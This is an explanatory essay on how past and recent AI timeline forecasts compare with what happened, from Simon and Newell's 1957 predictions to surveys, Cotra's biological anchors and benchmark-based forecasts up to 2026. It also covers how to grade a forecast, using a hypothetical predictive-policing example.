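# AI forecasts and missed dates: the record in policing and other sectors, and how to revise a forecast

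## What does it mean for AI to be late?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as recognising a face, translating a page or planning a route. Since the 1950s, people have predicted dates for its progress in research papers, sales brochures, government plans and interviews. Many of the predicted advances did not arrive on time, while others, particularly in the last few years, came sooner than forecast. Whether AI looks late depends a good deal on what kind of event the forecaster was dating. A hypothetical police tool can illustrate the different kinds.

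Suppose that in 2010 a small company starts work on software that reads a city's burglary reports and ranks the streets each morning by their risk of a break-in. Software that ranks places or people by estimated risk of crime, to guide what the police do, is called predictive policing. The founder gives investors four dates. By 2014 the software will work in a test on old records with the last month held back, picking out a tenth of the streets that contain half of that month's burglaries. By 2015 it will work in a field trial, with reports coming in late and misspelt and patrols in one district following the list. By 2017 half of the country's police forces will use it on every shift. By 2018 burglary in those forces' areas will be a tenth lower than it would have been without the software.

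The test succeeds in 2012, two years ahead of the founder's date, and the field trial succeeds in 2015, on time. Adoption takes longer. Some forces have years left on a contract with another supplier, some keep their records in a format the software can't read, and one police chief wants a lawyer's opinion before sending officers where the software suggests. Half of the forces don't use the software on every shift until 2022, five years late. By the end of 2026, nobody has shown the promised drop in burglary, which is at least eight years late and may never come. Patrols may have ignored the list, burglars may have moved a few streets over, or burglary may have fallen everywhere and no one kept a comparison group.

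The founder was too pessimistic about the engineering and far too optimistic about the effect on burglary, even though both forecasts were for the same product and came from the same slides. The dates for the test and the field trial are capability forecasts, which are dated claims about what an AI system will be able to do in a test or demonstration. A field trial counts as a demonstration, though a demanding one. The 2017 date is a deployment forecast, a claim about when a system will be in routine use at a stated scale, in this case half of all forces. The 2018 date is an effect forecast, a claim about what AI in use will change, such as crime, jobs or economic output. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes similar distinctions using four time scales.

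Deployment depends on budgets, law and training, which a laboratory test leaves out. An effect depends on these too, and on how people outside the police force behave, including burglars. The dates can also come out of order, because a force can buy software that never passed a decent test and use it for years.

If an event comes later than forecast, the AI is late and the forecast was too early. A forecast can miss in either direction, so the word "miss" is of little use without the direction.

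### Grading a forecast

Many AI forecasts are too vague to grade. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), which reviews possible reasons to distrust such forecasts, describes an interviewer who asked several researchers when machines would be roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. Those two events might happen decades apart, but a quick survey would have recorded both answers as forecasts of the same event. People also mean different things by "predict". Some name the year by which the event becomes more likely than not, and others name the year by which it seems almost certain.

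A gradable forecast has four parts: an event, a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. "Police will soon rely on AI" has none of them. "By 31 December 2030, at least half of the police forces in England and Wales will use burglary-ranking software on every shift, with 40% probability" has the first three. The rule might be to use the forces' replies to a freedom-of-information request in January 2031, counting merged forces as one. Without this precision, an enthusiast and a sceptic can look at the same year and both claim they were right.

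The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is unusual in publicly grading its predictions. Each issue ends with around ten predictions for the next twelve months, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and the next issue grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partials (for example, the right trend at the wrong size or through the wrong company) and 23 misses. That makes 48% on full hits alone, or 57% with half credit for partials. These grades are the report's own, and it advises readers to treat the partials with suspicion. Many of the misses were about timing. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It graded the prediction a miss a year later, but the prediction has since come true.

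Their formula doesn't include a probability, so a score of 48% is hard to interpret. It would be impressive for someone who gave each prediction a 30% chance and poor for someone who was 80% sure of each.

You can't tell from a single outcome whether a probability forecast was wrong. If an analyst gives a 30% chance that a particular city will put a patrol robot on its streets by the end of 2028, and the city does, the forecast may still have been sound, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. It would be equally hard to judge the forecast if the city didn't deploy one.

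If an analyst makes a hundred such forecasts, each at 30%, about 30 of the events should happen. If the forecasts are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the count is √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6, so the total should fall between 21 and 39 about 95% of the time. If 55 of the events happen, the analyst's probabilities were too low, because bad luck can't explain a gap that large. This calculation wouldn't apply to forecasts about a hundred police forces that are all waiting for the same court ruling, because those forecasts are not independent and behave more like one forecast.

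Forecasters who want a single number often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't. An analyst whose 30% events do happen 30% of the time averages 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. To do much better, the analyst has to tell in advance which cities will buy the robot. The score also depends on which questions are chosen. The State of AI Report notes that someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well and convey nothing.

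### The most likely year and the halfway year

News reports tend to reduce a forecast to one year. The forecaster usually has a spread of years in mind, and there is more than one way to pick a single year from it. Here is an invented spread, as of the end of 2026, for a deployment forecast of the year in which half of a country's police forces first use a new piece of software on every shift.

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
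|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 24% |
| 2029 | 13% | 37% |
| 2030 | 10% | 47% |
| 2031 | 8% | 55% |
| 2032 | 6% | 61% |
| 2033 | 5% | 66% |
| 2034–2040 (seven years together) | 20% | 86% |
| After 2040, or never | 14% | |

The modal date, the single most likely one, is 2028. The median date, by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, is in 2031. The median is later because the software can't arrive before 2027 but could arrive in 2045 or never. The many small chances of a long delay add up and move the median later, even though no single late year is more likely than 2028.

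If 2028 ends with the software still in only a handful of forces, a headline saying that the expert's AI prediction failed would be wrong, because the forecaster gave a 76% chance that the event would not happen by then. If 2040 also passed without the event, which has a 14% chance in the table, it would be more reasonable to doubt the forecast.

This happened with AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers later reported a large delay after comparing the group's old modal prediction with newer medians. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, already had medians of 2028 and 2031 when it came out, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their medians did move later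 during 2025, but part of the reported delay was only the difference between two statistics, like the three years between 2028 and 2031 in the table. The group concedes that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

### Three yardsticks

Capability forecasts need a measurable quantity, usually a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the model of that name, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Because the tasks stay the same, scores from different years are comparable, at least until a model gets nearly everything right and the benchmark can no longer measure progress.

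Benchmark tasks usually have answers that a computer can check, but a lot of paid work doesn't. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its own index of AI capabilities. One employer's standard is weak evidence about offices in general, but the result is still a reason not to infer a deployment date directly from a test score.

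The time horizon is an attempt to measure AI ability in a unit that means something outside a single test. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes the method. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. An AI then attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5, a model from August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

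GPT-5's two-hour figure describes the amount of human labour that the AI can replace with 50% success, as METR (2026) explained in a note on the measure's limits. It does not show that GPT-5 could work alone for two hours, and the AI is usually much quicker than a human. Its success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

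The number has since grown. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models of November 2026 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The figures follow a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The new set contains longer tasks, but the human times for them are mostly estimates because few people will spend weeks on a timed task.

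Equal multiples of task length also don't always mean equal increases in difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises with task length at a close to regular rate, so the problem is worse for old comparisons than for recent ones.

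The pace of progress is actual progress divided by forecast progress over the same period. A value of 1 means progress is on schedule. At 0.5, two years' worth of forecast progress takes four years. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The forecast was that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, so the pace of progress was 2.5 divided by 13, or about 0.2.

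The ratio is only as reliable as the forecast used to calculate it. In the same exercise, the AI Futures Project compared actual progress in the 80% time horizon for coding with two forecasts. That progress was 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of its 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph it had originally shared, which contained an error.

### "Always late" and "always ahead"

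Two common complaints about AI forecasts are that AI is always late and that it keeps beating them. The founder of the burglary company could give evidence for both, although they sound contradictory. People who say AI is late usually have deployment or effect forecasts in mind, such as cars without drivers, hospitals without radiologists and cities with less crime. Those who say it beats forecasts mostly point to capability forecasts, such as exam results and benchmark scores.

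The split is only a tendency, though, and there was an exception in November 2026. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from tests with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the test-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For OpenAI, the test-based horizon was nearly nine hours, and the internal one was about 16 minutes. Some of the gap must arise because the real tasks are messier than any in a test set, but Naam concludes that AI is far behind the AI 2027 scenario.

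Eleven days earlier, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had put AI five months ahead of that same scenario in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They used a different measure, the effect AI was already having on the speed of research at the AI company Anthropic. They put the speed-up at 1.7 times, based on a METR estimate that Anthropic's overall progress was running at about twice its historical rate. METR's range for that rate was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times.

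## Did AI arrive later than forecast from the 1950s to the 2010s?

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who founded AI research with Allen Newell and others, presented the pair's forecasts for computers in a speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The speech was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition"; a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem"; and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". Also by then, they expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

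They had a handful of working programs as evidence. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) mention one that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that found proofs of theorems, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a computer in Illinois that composed counterpoint. Simon told the audience that such examples were "still very few".

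The chess forecast was about thirty years too early. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, so what Simon and Newell expected to take ten years took nearly forty, a pace of progress of about 0.25. The theorem took almost as long. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Sullivan (1997) suggested the Robbins problem as the closest match. This algebra question dated from the 1930s, and a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved it in 1996. That met only half of the prediction, because the program proved the theorem but a person had thought of it.

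Nobody can grade the other two forecasts with much confidence. Psychology has no agreed list of theories to count. The music forecast doesn't specify which critics or how many. On a generous reading, the Illinois computer had already met it on the night of the speech, since Simon reported that a competent judge found its output aesthetically interesting.

At least one person could tell at the time that the chess date was wrong. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who read about the chess program behind the forecast and laughed at it "because I knew too much about chess".

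### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon made his other famous forecast in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage companies, writing that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The forecast was decades too early. Many later accounts give its deadline as 1985 instead of 1980, probably because the essay reappeared in Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*.

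Simon went on to argue against mass unemployment, although the sentence on its own sounds like a forecast of it. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that the next lines are about comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. Suppose a machine processes invoices a hundred times as fast as a clerk, and drives a digger over rough ground twice as fast as a driver. A firm with only a few machines gets the most out of them on invoices, so the driver keeps the job. Simon expected people to keep jobs longest where the work involves rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unscripted problem solving, or dealing with others face to face.

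*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) found that the predictions about the division of labour in Simon's 1960 essay "hold up remarkably well". Simon expected machine capabilities far too early but was fairly good at predicting how companies would use them. In recent years, forecasters have more often been better at predicting capabilities than how companies would use them.

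### Minsky's three forecasts

Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the other great optimist of the period, wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. The word "may" means this forecast could hardly fail. In 1967 he was firmer, writing that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s with the problem plainly unsolved. Minsky had changed his mind by then. American Heritage (2001) quotes both the 1967 forecast and his 1982 admission that the AI problem was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken".

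Minsky's most quoted forecast is the one least reliably attributed to him. Darrach (1970), in *Life* magazine, quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". His denial is believable because, as Muehlhauser shows, the article is full of mistakes. It misspells the name of the robot it describes, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and says the robot was ready to explore the moon alone for months when it could barely manage a straight corridor. A researcher in the laboratory said that the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. A list of failed AI forecasts should leave this one out, or at least mark it as disputed.

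The mathematician I. J. Good is a better example of an early forecaster, because he gave error bars and kept updating his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. The two events aren't quite the same, but over those eleven years his central date had moved roughly fifteen years later.

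The forecasts were far too early partly because many early researchers believed that whatever made a person good at chess was the core of intelligence, so a program that played well would be most of the way to doing everything else. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, drew on the experience of the robotics laboratory at Edinburgh to explain what was wrong with this. Everyone has practised walking about and handling objects for so long that nobody notices how hard it is. The computer that guided Apollo to the moon and back only had to handle conditions that a few equations describe completely. Michie thought it would be much harder to build a machine that could go "down to the tobacconist and back", because the stairs may be blocked, the door locked or the pavement wet.

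### The sceptics

Some researchers doubted the optimistic forecasts. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, Minsky bet that an existing IBM computer could read print faster than a person if it had the right program. John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

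The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Historians of AI disagree about him, and some say he was badly misinformed. Muehlhauser expected to agree, but after reading the 1965 report he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

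Dreyfus often stated his claims too broadly, though, writing that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer following symbolic rules written by people, as nearly all AI did then. Taken literally, such claims have failed, because digital computers now translate text and recognise faces. These systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, so the narrower claim holds up much better. But chess is evidence against even the narrower claim. Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions using rules written by people, a style of programming Dreyfus had expected to stall.

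In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government's research funders and concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact that researchers had promised. The government then stopped supporting AI research at every university except two. In the United States, an advisory committee had already found in 1966 that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none would soon be able to, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Both reviews judged how useful the research had been, so they are better evidence about forecasts of AI's effects than about forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive.

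After that, hardly any researchers offered dates for about two decades, so it is not true that experts have said "twenty years away" every year since the 1950s. Muehlhauser could find only three published predictions of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from the growth of computing power. The commercial boom of the 1980s was in expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. One of them, which configured computer orders, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Senior researchers still worried about inflated expectations, and at a 1984 panel they coined the phrase "AI winter" as a warning.

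### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Famous quotations are a poor sample of forecasts, so researchers have tried to collect them systematically. In *How We’re Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions that two Singularity Institute researchers had assembled from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong turned each into a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, and if the forecaster had named a year with a 50% chance, he used that. When a source reported many experts' views, he used the median expert's date, so a survey of dozens of people counted as one entry, just like a single remark in an interview. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about machines slightly below or well above human level.

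About a third of the predictions placed AI's arrival 16 to 25 years after they were made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper labelled expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 it labelled non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of predicting better than non-experts. They also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but dropped the idea because only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

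There were reasons to expect these forecasts to be poor. Experts tend to make good judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone forecasting human-level AI may wait a whole career to find out. It is also much easier to estimate how long known work will take than to predict when someone will have a new idea. The paper's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, because nobody could sensibly predict when it would be solved.

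The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. It had a column for how each forecaster had reached a date, and one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority", meaning roughly that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken it to mean that the forecaster was an expert, and they agreed that this was a mistake. As a result, the comparison counted the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a non-expert and put several people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in both groups.

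Armstrong then regrouped the forecasters by who they were. He separated researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which aims at the full range of human abilities, from other AI researchers.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
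| All groups | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. Ordinary AI researchers were half as likely as AGI researchers to predict a date 10 to 25 years away, and nearly three times as likely to predict one more than 75 years away. Each group is small, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Armstrong still saw a cluster at 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", so that part of the original finding holds.

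The sample of 95 forecasts also draws on a narrow range of people. In an edited version with 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts moved in the same circles as many of the forecasters. Researchers who knew the machine-learning community better might have collected a rather different set.

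### What computer scientists expected in 1972

The best evidence about the wider field is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, which Michie reported in 1973. They estimated how long it would be before computers showed intelligence at an adult human level. By Muehlhauser's reading, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes almost all of them as expecting it to take over 20 years, which doesn't fit the 27%. The difference probably comes from different readings of the answer "20 years" on a form with few options.

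Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median answer at 50 years, or 2022, which is longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. The true median may be somewhat shorter, because someone who thought 35 years might have had to round up to 50. If the answers in the middle band were spread evenly, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014.

If the best models of 2026 count as human-level, the typical respondent was four to twelve years too early over a span of more than fifty years, which would be a remarkably good forecast. But none of the six models that Hong tested met an employer's standard, and if the best models don't count, the forecast was too early by an amount that nobody knows yet. Either way, it was very different from Simon and Newell's forecast of ten years for chess.

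The poll has weaknesses. Michie called it a sample of subjective opinion, taken because there was no objective basis for a forecast, and respondents weren't asked how confident they were. By 1972, sixteen years after the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College, researchers had also had time to become disappointed, so the poll can't show what most of them thought in 1958. It does fit with what others were writing at the time. Firschein (1973) described machines as "still remote" from intelligence as complex as human thought.

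### Why early grading makes everyone look hasty

Using failed forecasts as evidence has a deeper problem, which would remain even if someone had recorded every forecast ever made. For example, ten people in 1960 might each name the year in which a machine will first pass some test, giving the dates 1970, 1975, 1980, 1990, 2000, 2020, 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2060. If a machine first passes in 2010, their median forecast is exactly right, because it lies halfway between 2000 and 2020.

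Here is how they look to someone who grades them along the way.

| Graded at the end of | Forecasts that can be graded | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1995 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2005 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2010 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

For fifty years, every forecast date in this group that arrived passed without the event, and a journalist in 2005 could truthfully write that all the predictions so far had been too optimistic. A forecast can't be shown to be too late until the event happens. When the machine passes, half of the group turns out to have been too cautious.

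The fifteen failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data call for caution. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so predictions whose dates had passed by then had to be too early, regardless of how sound the other eighty were.

Published forecasts also skew early because someone who thinks a machine is a century away is unlikely to write an article about it or be asked by journalists. Suppose the three most cautious people in the example, with dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060, never publish. The median of the remaining seven is 1990, which is twenty years too early, even though nobody has changed their mind. The real effects are hard to measure, but AI Impacts guessed in 2015 that public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than survey answers, and that choosing forecasters from an optimistic group makes the dates around two decades earlier still.

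Simon and Newell's chess forecast was still off by thirty years. All forecasts of that event can be graded now that it has happened, but a fair grade for the whole field on chess would also need the dates that everyone who didn't give a forecast, including the person who laughed, had in mind.

### Kurzweil's report card

One way around the problem is to find a forecaster who made many separate predictions for the same year and grade them all once that year has passed. Ray Kurzweil is the obvious candidate. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009 and later decades in great detail, from computing hardware to the machine monitoring of public places.

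Kurzweil judged that the great majority of his predictions for 2009 had come true. Volunteers later recruited by Armstrong to independently grade the 2009 predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* judged fewer than half of them true. A second round of volunteers graded the book's predictions for 2019 even more harshly. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the book among its five case studies and draws the general lesson that experts are overconfident.

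Much of the gap between the two sets of marks comes from wording. Suppose a book predicts that people will commonly use some device by 2009, and by then the device exists but few people own it. A grader who treats this as a capability forecast will mark it right, and one who treats it as a deployment forecast will mark it wrong. One of the graders was also Kurzweil himself, who wrote the book. Still, getting somewhat under half of a long list of specific ten-year predictions right isn't a bad result, given how many of them would have seemed strange in 1999. When Kurzweil was wrong, he was usually too early, because what he described had not yet happened or had not yet spread.

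Surveys can do something similar with many forecasters at once. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked a large sample of machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at a range of separate activities. For many of these activities, the researchers expected it to happen within ten years. Such forecasts can be checked one by one as their dates arrive, and some can prove wrong because AI reaches the milestone earlier than forecast.

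### How far the old record goes

There is solid evidence that the public optimists of the 1950s and 1960s repeatedly set dates that were decades too early, for events they had chosen themselves. But they were few, and the evidence that their whole field shared the mistake is much weaker. Most early papers on AI didn't mention dates, and no poll exists from before 1972. For the years before 1980, Grace counts only eleven other predictions in the data that Armstrong and Sotala used, compared with 63 people who answered the question in Michie's poll. Most of those 63 expected a wait of several decades.

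So it would be reasonable to add a couple of decades to a date that an enthusiastic founder of the field announced in 1960, but much harder to justify adding them to the median answer in a survey.

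## Have forecasts made since 2020 been too early or too late?

Since 2020, AI researchers, professional forecasters and the general public have mostly expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. The main exception is the leaders of AI companies, who have more often named dates that were too early. Adding ten years to a typical capability forecast from 2020, to correct for the kind of early predictions made in the 1960s, would have made it less accurate.

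### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI would match human abilities from the amount of computing needed to train it. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ calculations, but nobody knew how many it would take to match human abilities. She therefore based several guesses on biology and called them "biological anchors". One used the computing capacity of a human brain, and a far larger one used all the calculations that animal brains had carried out during evolution. She then took a weighted average of the guesses.

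Cotra then estimated how fast the industry would close the gap. She expected companies to spend more on training, chips to get cheaper, and better algorithms to get more out of each calculation. Multiplying these growth rates gives the growth of "effective compute". She forecast when effective compute would reach the requirement, with a median date in the early 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox to compare Cotra's growth rates with the real ones. Her figures implied that effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times a year. She was close on spending and chip prices. Her big error was assuming that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%.

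A simplified calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose effective compute has to grow a trillionfold (10¹²), roughly what Cotra's model required. At 3.6 times a year, this takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. At 10.7 times a year, it takes about 12. Correcting only the figure for algorithms raises the growth rate to about 8.3 and shortens the time to 13 years, so that figure accounts for most of the difference. Cotra's actual model was more complicated and gave a later date, but it had the same weakness. Tom Davidson's 2023 version had a median of 2043, but it gave 2030 when Crox put in the measured growth rates.

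The 30% came mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a program from 2012 had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers could tune their algorithms directly for an image test but not for a human-level AI that didn't exist yet. Her adjustment made the estimate less accurate, but it explains only about a third of the error, measured in ratios. The rest came from relying on the image data. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found the simple gains. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

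The growth rates behind the forecast were so far off that its date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, although nobody can grade the date itself yet. Cotra herself had moved her forecast to 2040 by 2022.

Cotra's recent forecasts are easier to check. In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. Faisal puts the best models of November at a working week, or about 40 hours. By that figure, her January forecast was too low and her March correction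 was too high. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). Its first round was in the summer of 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round, in which the panel answered one of the original questions again.

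In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with results up to October 2026. Todd writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
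| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks, so the typical panellist's forecasts were even further off. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they were close to that more than three years early. But his forecast of a six-hour time horizon looked about right in October, and his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) may prove too high.

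According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The superforecasters' poor results are surprising given their good records. They may have started from how rarely things change, an approach that works well for forecasting elections and wars.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years. A forecaster who sees it go from 2% to 4% and adds two points every six months will expect only 10%. The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100%, but by then the straight-line forecast is already far too low.

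The table is weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because better models raise all four numbers at once. But forecasters had made a similar mistake in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. An Open Philanthropy analysis found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated most other things, including growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

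### Thirty years early in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to VentureBeat, they expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years earlier, whereas Michie's remarks about the walk to the tobacconist would suggest the opposite order.

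In December 2024 AI Impacts put the question to more than 1,000 researchers, and their median answer was about 2054. That was about four years later than the median answer from a little over a year before, perhaps only because different people answered.

AI solved one of the problems 21 months later. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof using an unreleased model, and that it passed a check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. The agents took 88 hours. The computing cost at least $10 million, according to an estimate in Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), and the mathematicians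 who coordinated the agents did not contribute expertise in the subject.

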